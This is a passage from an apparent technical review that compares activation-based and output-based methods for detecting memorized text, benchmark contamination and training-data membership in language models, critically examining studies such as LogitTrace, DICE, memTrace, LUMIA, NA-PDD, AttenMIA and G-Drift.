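*Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (Slonski, 2024) reports much stronger results. Slonski collected 100 passages that Pythia 1B had memorized, such as speeches and licenses, and paired each with a similar passage it had not memorized. Across 10,000 tokens, the activation of a single neuron separated the two groups with 99% accuracy. Slonski then used another neuron to label two million tokens of general text, and probes trained on those labels reached 99.9% accuracy. The 99.9% figure measures agreement with the neuron's labels, not with a record of the training data, but the probes were also close to 100% accurate on the original paired passages.

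Slonski kept a passage as memorized only if the model predicted its tokens with very high confidence. A threshold on token probability might therefore have worked almost as well as a detector built on activations, but the paper did not test one, so it cannot show that activations are better.

The probe found memorized text that an average loss would miss. Slonski examined 1,000 sequences that the probe flagged even though their average loss was above 2. Of these, 79.2% were largely memorized but contained a few hard-to-predict tokens, such as a new name in a standard template. Another 18% were short calls to action and disclaimers, which Slonski considers false alarms. An output-based score for short windows could also find much of the memorized text.

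The probe also made errors that a detector using output probabilities would not have made. When Slonski put five memorized speeches before an unmemorized one, the probe's reading at layer 9 rose from 0.2 to 52 on a scale of 100, although the model's predictions barely changed.

Other results suggest that a model's activations differ depending on why it is confident in its next token. Token probabilities are usually close to 1 for both memorized and repeated text. When five exact copies of a memorized speech came before it, the memorization probe's last-layer reading fell from 98.6 to 40.8, while a separate repetition probe's reading rose from 2.5 to 100. But a simple search of the prompt for earlier copies would also reveal the repetition.

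Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, tested whether a probe can recognize a memorized passage that it did not train on. They paired each passage with a paraphrase, trained the probe on all pairs but one, and tested it on the pair left out. They then used the same procedure to tell two paraphrases apart, and subtracted that accuracy from the first. The difference, averaged over layers, ranged from 0.191 to 0.347 in three models.

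Part of this gap cannot come from memorization, because a copy of the model with random weights also showed one. In a test with seven passages, the average gap was 0.323 for Pythia-70M and 0.188 for the random copy. However, the two gaps appeared in different layers, and the trained model's gap peaked at 0.643 in layer 4. The researchers selected these passages by their log-probability, so an output-based score would separate the groups by design. They also tested 30 passages they had confirmed were in the training data, and the gap peaked at 0.413. None of these tests compared the probe with an output-based score.

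Another experiment suggests that the probe detects something other than how likely the model is to recite the text. When Rupa and Andy removed the probe's direction from the hidden states at layer 4, the gap at that layer fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but the log-probability of the memorized text fell by at most 0.116 per token. The probe could be detecting a trace of training that the model doesn't use to produce its output. It could also be detecting a difference between the texts themselves, since the memorized passages have standard wording and the paraphrases do not.

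## Do layer-by-layer predictions still reveal a memorized test question after rewording?

LogitTrace, a detector that follows a model's digit predictions through its layers, can still distinguish leaked math problems from clean ones after rewording. On rephrased problems, it beat perplexity for all four models in its main test. But the leaked and clean problems came from different sources, and the detector may be responding to how easy a problem is, which rewording doesn't change. An experiment that trained a model on problems the detector had classified as clean provides better evidence, but it did not compare the detector with perplexity.

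### Leaks in other words

Reworded test questions are common in training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, which are examples that differ in wording from a test question but teach the model how to solve it. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and for 76% of the problems in a benchmark from the contest site Codeforces. They searched only 1% of the pretraining data, so the true share for Codeforces is probably higher. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

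Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points both on that half and on the other half, whose questions had no duplicates in the fine-tuning data. Leaks can therefore inflate a model's score even on questions that did not leak.

Perplexity is poorly suited to detecting leaked test questions that have been reworded, because it depends on the exact words. A paraphrase of a memorized question may be no more predictable to the model than any other question. The answer stays the same, however, and LogitTrace uses the model's layer-by-layer predictions of the answer instead of the wording of the question.

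### From digit predictions to a score

The researchers first posted the method in September 2025 under the name MemLens. It works on math problems with numerical answers. They give the model a problem followed by "Answer:" and apply the logit lens after every layer. From each layer's prediction they keep only the digits, and normalize their probabilities into shares $p_\ell(0)$ to $p_\ell(9)$. These ten shares, their entropy and the largest share make 12 features per layer. Another 12 features are the changes in these values from one layer to the next. For example, if the digit 7 has a share of 0.7 and the digit 2 has a share of 0.3, the largest share is 0.7 and the entropy is 0.61. If the shares in the next layer are 0.9 and 0.1, the largest share has risen by 0.2 and the entropy has fallen by 0.29.

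The researchers then standardize each feature within each problem by subtracting its average over the layers and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes the feature's absolute level. For example, if the maximum is 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 over four layers for one problem and 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 for another, both become −1, −1, 1, 1. The classifier therefore can't directly use the model's final confidence, as a threshold on the final probability would, and has to rely mainly on how the features change across layers.

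The classifier is a convolutional network with about 79,000 parameters. Its three convolutional layers combine features from neighboring layers of the language model, up to seven at a time. The network then averages the results across the language model's layers and classifies the input as "contaminated" or "clean". Averaging loses the exact position of each pattern, but it can still reflect how early a digit becomes the dominant prediction, because a digit that does so earlier dominates in more layers.

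The researchers trained the classifier on 80% of the problems and kept the version with the highest AUC on the other 20%. If the reported detection rates come from that same 20%, they are somewhat too high.

They found that the models' predictions tended to settle on a digit earlier on contaminated problems and more gradually on clean ones. But the early layers were not enough for accurate detection. With only the first third of the layers, the F1 score was 68.7 for Qwen2.5-7B and 64.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. If the two classes were equally common, flagging every problem would score 66.7. The first half of the layers gave 81.4 and 75.8, and all the layers gave 95.2 and 88.9. They did not report results for the last layer alone, which would show how much of this accuracy the model's output could provide.

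### Original and reworded problems

We can compare LogitTrace with perplexity by subtracting each method's false-positive rate from its detection rate, so that a perfect detector scores 100 points and guessing scores 0. On the original wording, neither method was consistently better. LogitTrace scored about 73 points for Qwen3-8B and perplexity about 30, but perplexity did better for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with about 92 points to 84. LogitTrace was slightly ahead for Qwen2.5-7B, and the two tied for Llama 3.1 8B.

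The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the problems in three ways: a paraphrase, a version with small changes in wording, and a French translation. All numbers and formulas had to stay the same. On the paraphrases, LogitTrace was ahead for all four models. The researchers report that it can separate contaminated from clean problems across different versions of the input.

This test puts perplexity at a disadvantage it would not have in a real audit, where the auditor has the original test question and can compute its perplexity. In practice, rewording is a problem when the training data contain a paraphrase and the test contains the original. This experiment covers the reverse case, where the training data contain the original and the model is tested on the paraphrase.

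### Are the contaminated problems just easier?

The contaminated problems came from older contests, and the researchers kept only those that the model could complete, so a baseline that checks for completion detected 100% of them by design. The clean problems came from newer or different sources. The two groups may differ in topic, format and difficulty, so a text-only classifier might separate them, even after rewording, because the numbers and formulas remain. The researchers varied the detector's architecture and layers, but those tests don't measure how much the texts differ.

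Other studies cast doubt on the labels. The researchers put Minerva Math in the clean group and describe it as released after the models they tested. But Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, trace it to a 2022 paper, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* treats it as contaminated because training with meaningless rewards greatly changed Qwen2.5-Math's accuracy on it.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well models could complete the text of problems from these benchmarks. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of MATH-500, a set of older problems, but for only 0.4% of Minerva Math and none of LiveMathBench, a newer set. The low Minerva Math result suggests that the model did not memorize that benchmark word for word, but it doesn't rule out training on reworded versions.

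Completion can also produce false alarms, apparently because some short endings are easy to guess. Given the first 80% of each problem from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest held after the models' release, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 5 of 30 exactly, while Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B completed 3 each. Given only 60%, none of the models completed any.

Question difficulty could explain why a model's prediction settles in early layers both before and after rewording. Results from Belrose and colleagues suggest that predictions settle in earlier layers when the answer is easy, and a paraphrase is usually about as easy as the original. A detector of easy questions would therefore keep working after rewording, just as a detector of memorized questions would.

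One of the LogitTrace examples shows how hard it is to tell whether a model remembered an answer or calculated it. A model correctly answered that a regular pentagon must turn 72 degrees before it matches its original position. It also gave 60 degrees for a hexagon and 80 degrees for an imaginary polygon with 4.5 sides. The model can evidently divide 360 by the number of sides, so even if it settled early on 7, the first digit of 72, that would not prove it remembered the answer.

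Question difficulty could also explain the results on MMLU. The detector for Qwen2.5-Math-7B flagged 94.9% of MMLU's math questions, and the model's accuracy was 33 percentage points higher on those questions than on the others. The researchers suggest that much of the model's success may come from recall, but the same gap would appear if the detector flagged easy questions. They had no contamination labels to check the flags against.

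### Training a model on clean problems

The researchers avoided differences between texts in another experiment, which used the same problems before and after training. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on clean problems using LoRA, a method that keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two smaller matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$, and a higher rank gives the model more room to store new information. The researchers set $\alpha = 2r$, trained for 32 passes over the data and repeated the experiment with different ranks. They then applied the existing detector without retraining it.

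Before fine-tuning, the detector flagged 2.2% of the problems. Afterwards it flagged 44.3% at rank 256 and 45.1% at rank 512. For one problem the researchers followed in detail, the predicted probability of contamination rose from 0.20 to 0.62 at rank 16, 0.92 at rank 64 and 0.98 at rank 256. The problems were the same before and after fine-tuning, so differences between sources cannot explain the increase.

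But the experiment does not show that the detector recognizes the specific problems in the fine-tuning data. Thirty-two passes over math problems might make the model commit to a digit earlier on any math problem. To test this, the researchers could have withheld a random half of the clean problems from fine-tuning and checked whether the detector flagged those too. They also saw the model commit early to digits that were not part of the correct answer, which can't be recall of that answer but is also hard to explain by the problem being easy.

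The detection rate is also lower than in the main test. For Llama 3.1 8B, an F1 score of 88.9 for the contaminated class would require the detector to catch at least 80% of the contaminated problems, but it caught only 45.1% of the problems that the same model had just trained on 32 times. LoRA may leave a different trace from ordinary training, or some of the accuracy in the main test may have come from differences between the sources.

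Training raised the model's exact-match rate, a simple check of its output, by 60.7 points, from 17.8% to 78.5%. It raised the share of problems the detector flagged by less, 42.9 points. The researchers did not report perplexity in this experiment. *No Memorization, No Detection* (2026) uses a design that would allow a direct comparison, because it computes both perplexity and Min-K% on test prompts included in a model's fine-tuning data.

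The first version of the LogitTrace paper called the LoRA results strong causal evidence that the patterns result from memorization. The later version describes the detector's predictions as diagnostic evidence, not proof that a problem was in the training data.

### Same questions, different models

In *DICE*, Tu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) compared an internal-state detector with output-based scores on reworded questions, and they tested rewording in both directions. They fine-tuned three copies of Llama 2 7B on general instructions. For two of the copies, they mixed in half the test questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math, using the original questions for one and GPT-4 paraphrases for the other. The third, clean copy trained only on the general instructions.

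Their detector, also called DICE, takes the hidden state at the last position from the layer where a contaminated and a clean model differ most. A small neural network then predicts whether the state came from a contaminated model. Each comparison used the same questions for both models, with these AUCs:

| Wording in training | Wording in the test | DICE | Perplexity | zlib ratio | Min-K% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
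| Original | Original | 1.000 | 0.577 | 0.501 | 0.917 |
| Original | Paraphrase | 0.999 | 0.218 | 0.234 | 0.147 |
| Paraphrase | Original | 0.995 | 0.202 | 0.237 | 0.343 |
| Paraphrase | Paraphrase | 0.996 | 0.629 | 0.665 | 0.938 |

The output-based scores failed in both directions, but Min-K%'s AUC of 0.147 still reflects a signal. Reversing the score would give an AUC of 0.853, because the paraphrases were usually less predictable to the contaminated model than to the clean one. But an investigator would not know whether to reverse it, since the direction depends on whether the wording matches the training data.

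DICE may get its near-perfect results by recognizing the model instead of the leaked question. Its positive training examples all came from one model and its negative examples from another, so any consistent difference between the models would be enough to tell the examples apart. It also had an AUC of 0.999 on the other half of GSM8K, which neither model had trained on. Tu and colleagues count these detections as correct because they define contamination to include training on similar questions. That is reasonable for judging a benchmark score, since in a related experiment, adding the first half of GSM8K as 2% of the training data raised accuracy on the second half from 5.6% to 18.1%. But DICE can't show which questions leaked, because it also flags similar questions that the model never trained on.

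DICE doesn't flag every question given to a contaminated model. It mostly gave low scores to problems from the MATH benchmark and separated them from GSM8K questions with an AUC of 0.92. This comparison used a single model, but the two benchmarks contain different kinds of text.

A random split is needed to hold both the model and the type of text constant. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) used a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose training data included a random subset of questions from the benchmark PIQA, repeated 7 or 50 times. A classifier given only the text distinguished included from withheld questions with about 51% accuracy, compared with 86% on WikiMIA, where the included and withheld texts differ in date.

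Braun found no reliable sign of contamination in linear probes on the hidden states. One of four comparisons looked significant, with a p-value of 0.0075, but this rose to 0.0745 after accounting for uncertainty in the baseline. That comparison used the questions repeated 7 times, although 50 repetitions should leave a stronger trace. Braun tested for a particular change in probe accuracy across layers and did not include digit predictions or reworded questions, so LogitTrace might still detect a signal that this test missed.

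## How large are the reported gains of classifiers trained on hidden states?

Researchers have reported AUCs up to 0.38 higher for classifiers trained on hidden states and attention weights than for the best output-based score on the same texts. Many reported gains are much smaller, and some are negative. AUCs also vary between detectors, with one reaching 0.86 and another 0.58 on Wikipedia text from the Pile with the same language model. All these studies test whether a text was in the training data, so their labels do not come from the model's output.

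### memTrace: many features and a random forest

The largest gains come from memTrace, a detector that Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Neural Breadcrumbs*. They suspected that a model's intermediate layers process seen and unseen texts differently, even when its final predictions are similar.

memTrace computes five groups of features from a text. One group measures how much each layer changes the hidden state at each position $t$:

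$$\text{distance}_t = \|h_{\ell+1,t} - h_{\ell,t}\|, \qquad \text{similarity}_t = \cos(h_{\ell+1,t},\, h_{\ell,t})$$

If a layer changes a hidden state from (3, 4) to (6, 8), the distance is 5 and the similarity is 1, because the vector doubles in length but keeps its direction. If the layer instead changes (3, 4) to (−4, 3), the distance is about 7.1 and the similarity is 0. For each pair of neighboring layers, memTrace records the average, spread and extremes of these values across the text, along with the positions of the extremes.

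Another group describes the next-token predictions at each layer, including their entropy, the highest token probability, and the gap between that and the second highest. The attention features measure how concentrated the attention weights are and how far back each token attends, with some computed for individual attention heads. Of the remaining two groups, one measures how much each new token shifts the average hidden state, and the other compares particular positions, such as the first and last tokens.

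Some of these features come from the final predictions, so memTrace combines internal and output-based information. But none of them is the probability of the token that actually follows, so perplexity is not one of the inputs.

A random forest then classifies the text. It consists of 100 to 400 decision trees, each of which applies a series of thresholds to the features, and it combines their answers. For the Pile, the researchers used the MIMIR benchmark, which has 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen texts for each subset. They trained the forest on 80% of the texts and tested it on the rest, averaging over five such splits. The table shows the range of AUCs across seven models, from Pythia-70M to LLaMA-7B:

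| Texts | Perplexity | zlib ratio | Fine-tuned score deviation | memTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (Pile) | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.54 | 0.47–0.50 | 0.65–0.90 |
| PubMed Central (Pile) | 0.49–0.52 | 0.50–0.52 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.59–0.89 |
| Hacker News (Pile) | 0.49–0.52 | 0.50–0.53 | 0.47–0.50 | 0.71–0.85 |
| GitHub (Pile) | 0.61–0.70 | 0.63–0.71 | 0.37–0.49 | 0.67–0.78 |
| WikiMIA | 0.58–0.65 | 0.59–0.62 | 0.81–0.92 | 0.79–0.94 |
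| BookMIA | 0.57–0.61 | 0.60–0.63 | 0.95–0.99 | 0.91–0.99 |

On Wikipedia, PubMed Central and Hacker News, the output-based scores perform close to random guessing, and memTrace performs much better. For the Pythia models, the standard deviation of memTrace's AUC across the five splits was at most 0.05, so chance cannot explain most of these gains. On Wikipedia and PubMed Central, the weakest results are for Pythia-70M, the smallest model. On Wikipedia, the AUC hardly changes from Pythia-410M (0.87) to Pythia-6.9B (0.89).

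On GitHub, memTrace scores only 0.02 to 0.07 higher than the zlib ratio. Makhija and colleagues attribute its lower scores there to the many passages shared by seen and unseen code. When they used a version of the benchmark where less than 20% of an unseen text's 13-word sequences also occur in the training data, memTrace's AUC for the four Pythia models rose from 0.67–0.77 to 0.81–0.85.

On WikiMIA, an output-based method called fine-tuned score deviation beat memTrace on five of the seven models. It trains the language model on a few unseen texts and measures how much the perplexity of each candidate text falls. The drop is usually larger for unseen texts. A method that fine-tunes the model to classify texts as seen or unseen also beat memTrace on five of the seven. Makhija and colleagues attribute these results to WikiMIA's distinctive properties, but those properties could also have helped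 memTrace.

The paper and the 2026 conference version of *Neural Breadcrumbs* both report an average AUC of 0.85 for memTrace. The plain average of the 42 results summarized in the table is 0.825.

### Which layers work best, and what happens with near-copies

When the researchers also tested features from one layer at a time, the middle layers gave the highest AUC. The final layer did worse, which they see as one reason output-based scores find so little. But a classifier that recognized a text's topic or style might also work best on middle-layer features, so this result does not show what kind of information memTrace uses.

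The researchers found that the entropy of the model's predictions varied more from token to token in texts the model had seen than in texts it had not. They interpret this as the model becoming very confident at points where it recognizes the text. At the final layer, this variation can be computed from the output probabilities, but none of the study's baselines measured it.

A test with near-copies gives a better idea of what the classifier responds to. MIMIR includes altered versions of its texts, in which BERT has replaced about 15% of the words. The researchers applied their trained classifier to these versions without retraining it:

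| Texts | Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Pythia-70M | 90.1% | 26.4% |
| Wikipedia | Pythia-1B | 91.0% | 14.6% |
| PubMed Central | Pythia-70M | 75.2% | 27.0% |
| PubMed Central | Pythia-1B | 85.0% | 12.9% |

Recall is the share of altered seen texts that the classifier flagged, so it missed most of them. Replacing 15% of the words rarely changes a text's topic, which suggests that topic alone does not explain memTrace's results on the original texts.

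The high precision shows that some of the signal remained. If the test had equal numbers of altered seen and altered unseen texts, a precision of 91% means the classifier flagged the seen ones about ten times as often. The replacements may have made both groups look less like seen text, so few texts of either kind passed the threshold. The paper does not report an AUC for the altered texts, which would show how much of the separation remained.

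### LUMIA: one averaged vector per layer

Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2024), in *LUMIA*, used a simpler detector. For each layer, they averaged the hidden states over all $n$ tokens of a text:

$$A_\ell(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_{\ell,j}$$

They then trained a separate probe on the averages from each layer and reported the AUC of the best layer. They call these linear probes, but built them as small neural networks. They trained each probe on 80% of the labeled texts and averaged the results over three random splits.

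The averaging discards the order of the tokens and the differences between their hidden states. If the hidden states at two positions are (1, 5) and (3, 1), their average is (2, 3), the same as if both had been (2, 3). A sign of recognition at only a few tokens in a long text would therefore have little effect on the input to the probe.

LUMIA's gains on the Pile are much smaller than memTrace's. These are the results for the version of Pythia-12B trained on deduplicated data, using the same level of text overlap as memTrace's main test:

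| Pile subset | Perplexity | Best output-based score | LUMIA | Gain over the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.578 (reference model) | 0.570 | −0.008 |
| GitHub | 0.678 | 0.690 (zlib ratio) | 0.770 | +0.080 |
| PubMed Central | 0.506 | 0.559 (reference model) | 0.580 | +0.021 |
| Web pages | 0.516 | 0.582 (reference model) | 0.600 | +0.018 |
| arXiv | 0.527 | 0.555 (reference model) | 0.577 | +0.022 |
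| Mathematics exercises | 0.485 | 0.514 (reference model) | 0.600 | +0.086 |
| Hacker News | 0.512 | 0.549 (reference model) | 0.584 | +0.035 |

The average gain in AUC is 0.077 over perplexity, but only 0.036 over the best output-based score. Each test used about 200 seen and 200 unseen texts. With samples this small, the AUC of a probe with no predictive power has a standard deviation of about 0.029, and averaging three splits lowers this to 0.017 at best. The gains of about 0.02 could therefore be due to chance, though chance is a less likely explanation for the gains on GitHub and the mathematics exercises.

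The main gain the paper reports is an average increase of about 15.7% relative to the baseline's AUC, so an increase from 0.485 to 0.600 counts as 24%. The largest gain, 129%, compares LUMIA's AUC of 0.95 on mathematics exercises with a reference-model AUC of 0.414, which is worse than guessing. Perplexity had an AUC of 0.921 on the same texts.

Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues also tested versions of the benchmark with less overlap between the unseen texts and the training data. In the strictest version, LUMIA's AUC on PubMed Central rose from 0.58 to 0.98, and Min-K%'s rose from 0.512 to 0.792. Every kind of detector can more easily pick out unseen texts that share few phrases with the training data. The filter that raised memTrace's GitHub scores also raised the zlib ratio's AUC for Pythia-12B, from 0.690 to 0.829, so memTrace's rise does not imply a larger advantage over output-based scores.

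### Dated benchmarks and text-only classifiers

LUMIA's highest scores come mostly from benchmarks that separate seen and unseen texts by date. For several of these, the paper also lists the AUC of text-only classifiers:

| Benchmark | Text-only classifier | LUMIA |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 0.987 | 0.99 |
| Gutenberg books | 0.964 | 0.98 |
| One month of arXiv papers | 0.684 | 0.93 |
| Wikipedia, split by date | 0.799 | 0.93 |
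| arXiv, split at August 2020 | 0.756 | 0.86 |

On WikiMIA and the Gutenberg books, LUMIA scores barely higher than a classifier that cannot detect memorization, so its scores there are not evidence that hidden states reveal membership.

LUMIA is clearly ahead on the other three benchmarks, with its largest lead, about 0.25, on one month of arXiv papers. Some of this lead could come from memorization, but a probe might also be better than the simple text-only classifiers at recognizing newer topics and vocabulary. Training the same probe on the hidden states of a model that saw neither group of texts would help separate these explanations.

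In the Pythia models, probes for the dated benchmarks began to reach their best results around layers 3 to 5. Probes for the Pile subsets did best around layer 10 and layers 15 to 18. If early layers mainly represent words and short phrases, we would expect this pattern from probes that recognize newer vocabulary. But the evidence is weak because the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

### Two detectors, the same model, different answers

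The papers on memTrace and LUMIA both include GPT-Neo 2.7B and four of the same Pile subsets:

| Pile subset | Perplexity in the memTrace paper | Perplexity in the LUMIA paper | memTrace | LUMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.51 | 0.513 | 0.86 | 0.584 |
| PubMed Central | 0.50 | 0.490 | 0.72 | 0.566 |
| Hacker News | 0.51 | 0.502 | 0.78 | 0.590 |
| GitHub | 0.70 | 0.699 | 0.72 | 0.772 |

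The perplexity results are nearly identical, so the two teams probably used the same texts or very similar ones. Yet memTrace's AUC is 0.28 higher on Wikipedia and 0.05 lower on GitHub.

The results may disagree because memTrace uses differences between tokens, which LUMIA's averaging removes. memTrace also uses attention weights. Text length could also contribute, because some of memTrace's features depend on it. For example, a token can attend further back in a long text than in a short one, so if seen and unseen texts differ in length, their average attention distances would differ too. Neither paper compares the two detectors, so the reason for the disagreement is unknown.

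### NA-PDD: counting active neurons

NA-PDD, a method from *Identifying Pre-training Data in LLMs* (Tang, Zhu and Yang, 2025), uses the activity of individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks. A neuron counts as active when its output exceeds a threshold. The researchers counted how many of 100 seen and 100 unseen texts activated each neuron. They labeled it a member neuron if it was active for more than 1.5 times as many seen texts as unseen ones, and a non-member neuron if the reverse was true.

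For example, a neuron that is active for 60 seen texts and 30 unseen texts is a member neuron, while one that is active for 60 seen and 45 unseen texts gets no label. The rule depends only on the ratio, so a neuron that is active for three seen texts and one unseen text also qualifies, although such a small difference could easily be due to chance.

NA-PDD then selects the ten layers where member neurons most outnumber non-member neurons. To score a new text, it measures the share of member neurons and the share of non-member neurons that the text activates in each of these layers. It averages each share over the ten layers and divides the member average by the non-member average. If the averages are 40% and 20%, the score is 2.

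In the headline result, a classifier trained on hidden states reached an AUC of 0.997 for OPT-6.7B on a new benchmark of news articles, compared with 0.718 for an output-based method called DC-PDD. The zlib ratio, another output-based score, reached 0.807 in the same test, which reduces the gain from 0.279 to 0.190. An earlier probe on hidden states reached 0.901.

All the articles in this benchmark date from August 2017, but the unseen ones are machine-made rewrites. Tang and colleagues produced them by translating articles into French and back, replacing 15% of the tokens with BERT's suggestions, or having another model rephrase them. A detector could therefore do well by recognizing machine-edited text. In its near-copy test, memTrace classified most seen texts as unseen once BERT had altered them in much the same way, which adds to this concern.

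The gains are smaller on benchmarks where people wrote both groups of texts. On WikiMIA, NA-PDD reached 0.758 for Pythia-2.8B, compared with 0.665 for the best output-based score, and 0.716 for OPT-6.7B, compared with 0.673. On ArxivMIA, a collection of abstracts, it led by only 0.013 for TinyLLaMA-1.1B and 0.026 for OpenLLaMA-13B.

### AttenMIA: changes in attention

Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026), in *AttenMIA*, used only attention weights. One set of features measures how attention patterns differ between neighboring layers, for example how far the center of attention moves. If a token's attention weights on positions 1, 2 and 3 are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its center of attention is 1.7. If the weights in the next layer are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the center moves by 0.9, to 2.6.

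The other set measures how attention changes when the researchers delete some tokens, replace some with unrelated ones, or put an unrelated passage in front of the text. The paper predicts larger changes for seen texts at one point, but later predicts larger changes for unseen ones. The detector works either way because a small neural network learns from labeled examples which texts show larger changes.

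On 32-token WikiMIA texts, the features that compare layers had an average AUC of 0.990 across five models. The best output-based method, RECALL, had 0.901. It measures how much a text's probability changes when an unseen passage comes before it. The difference was much larger at a false-positive rate of 1%, where AttenMIA caught 87.3% of the seen texts and RECALL caught 17.5%. But a text-only classifier can also reach 0.987 on WikiMIA, so these results provide little evidence about memorization.

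AttenMIA's average AUC fell to 0.948 for texts of 128 tokens. Zaree and colleagues suggest that longer texts add noise that hides the membership signal. Makhija and colleagues, by contrast, attribute memTrace's AUCs near 1 on BookMIA to the length of the passages.

On the Pile subsets in MIMIR, the version of AttenMIA that alters the text had an average AUC of 0.83 to 0.87 across three Pythia models. The paper reports a 55% improvement over RECALL, which did little better than guessing here. Perplexity averaged 0.69 to 0.70, which is 0.14 to 0.17 lower than AttenMIA. AttenMIA did best on code and mathematics exercises (0.99 or higher) and worst on web pages, Hacker News and Wikipedia (0.66 to 0.74).

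These results are not directly comparable with memTrace's. For Pythia-6.9B, perplexity had an AUC of 0.64 on Wikipedia and 0.88 on GitHub in the AttenMIA paper, but 0.52 and 0.65 in the memTrace paper. The AttenMIA experiments probably used a version of the benchmark with less overlap between seen and unseen texts.

The researchers also tested whether AttenMIA can identify recited text. They had GPT-2 continue 14,000 short snippets from the web and measured how closely each continuation matched the real one. Across the 1,000 most similar and 1,000 least similar continuations, AttenMIA's score had a correlation of 0.48 with this similarity, compared with 0.32 for the best output-based score, a version of the zlib ratio. Leaving out the continuations in between probably raised both correlations.

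One of the paper's two examples shows a problem with this test. GPT-2 continued "Egypt El Salvador Equatorial Guinea Eritrea" with an alphabetical list of countries, and AttenMIA gave it the maximum score of 1.0. A model trained on many such lists could produce this one without having memorized a particular page.

### G-Drift: nudging the model away from an answer

G-Drift changes the language model slightly before it examines the hidden states a second time. Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *G-Drift MIA*, gave the model a question and computed its loss on the first token of the answer. They then took one step of gradient ascent, which changes the weights $\theta$ to make that answer less likely:

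$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\text{loss}(x, y)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the answer token and $\eta$ is the step size, 0.01. G-Drift adds the gradient, whereas ordinary training subtracts it. Before and after the step, G-Drift records the loss, the raw score of the answer token, and the position of the last layer's hidden state along a fixed random direction, which gives six features. The seventh is the distance the hidden state moved. A logistic regression classifier combines the features, and the researchers restore the original weights before testing the next question.

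The researchers fine-tuned three models on the seen question-answer pairs, so the experiment tests detection of text the models were recently and deliberately trained on. The unseen pairs had either correct answers about events after the models' original training or plausible wrong answers. Each of the three datasets had 1,000 pairs, half of them seen.

G-Drift's AUC ranged from 0.90 to more than 0.999. Min-K% was the best output-based score in all nine comparisons, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.90, and it tied with G-Drift in one of them. Perplexity's AUC was only 0.50 to 0.62, which is surprisingly low for models that had just trained on half of the answers, especially since Min-K% uses the same token probabilities.

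The gradient step contributed little. Without the features recorded after it, the AUC on the WikiMIA questions fell from 0.960 to 0.950 for LLaMA, from 0.9998 to 0.988 for GPT-Neo and from 0.999 to 0.991 for Gemma. Most of the performance therefore came from the loss, the raw score and one number from the hidden state, all measured in the unchanged model. The initial hidden state depends only on the question, so it cannot distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question and can help only when the seen and unseen questions differ.

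The paper also gives conflicting accounts of what the step does. On average, hidden states moved less along the random direction for seen pairs than for unseen pairs (0.332 versus 0.505, normalized). In an example about the Eiffel Tower, however, the hidden states moved about 0.99 when the pair was in the training data and less than 0.1 when it was not. Ranjan and colleagues interpret both results as signs of stable memory.

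### Gains over the best output-based score

The table compares each detector with the best output-based score from the same study. Ranges cover different models or datasets, and the AttenMIA results are averages. A negative gain means the output-based score did better.

| Study | Features | Data | Best output-based AUC | Detector's AUC | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makhija and colleagues (memTrace) | Layer changes, entropy, attention | Pile: Wikipedia | 0.52–0.54 | 0.65–0.90 | +0.12 to +0.37 |
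| | | Pile: GitHub | 0.64–0.72 | 0.67–0.78 | +0.02 to +0.07 |
| | | WikiMIA | 0.81–0.98 | 0.79–0.94 | −0.18 to +0.01 |
| Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues (LUMIA) | Averaged hidden states | Seven Pile subsets, Pythia-12B | 0.51–0.69 | 0.57–0.77 | −0.01 to +0.09 |
| | | WikiMIA | 0.98 | 0.99 | +0.01 |
| Tang and colleagues (NA-PDD) | Active neurons | News and machine-made rewrites | 0.71–0.82 | 0.92–1.00 | +0.16 to +0.21 |
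| | | WikiMIA and ArxivMIA | 0.56–0.67 | 0.57–0.76 | +0.01 to +0.09 |
| Zaree and colleagues (AttenMIA) | Attention weights | WikiMIA, 32 tokens | 0.90 | 0.99 | +0.09 |
| | | Seven Pile subsets | 0.69–0.70 | 0.83–0.87 | +0.14 to +0.17 |
| Ranjan and colleagues (G-Drift) | Loss, raw score and hidden state before and after a gradient step | Questions used in fine-tuning | 0.82–0.90 | 0.90–1.00 | 0.00 to +0.17 |

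## Do the gains survive when seen and unseen texts are matched?

The gains mostly disappear when seen and unseen texts are matched. One probe beat every output-based score on benchmarks that separate seen from unseen texts by date. When researchers planted texts in the training data themselves, it led by only one or two points of AUC in one test and did worse than guessing in another. A second probe, tested under stricter conditions, found no reliable sign of contamination. The main exception is memTrace, which had AUCs of up to 0.90 on well-matched Wikipedia articles. Memorization probably doesn't explain that top score, though, because it came from a model whose training had nothing to do with how the articles were divided.

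### How dates and sources give the answer away

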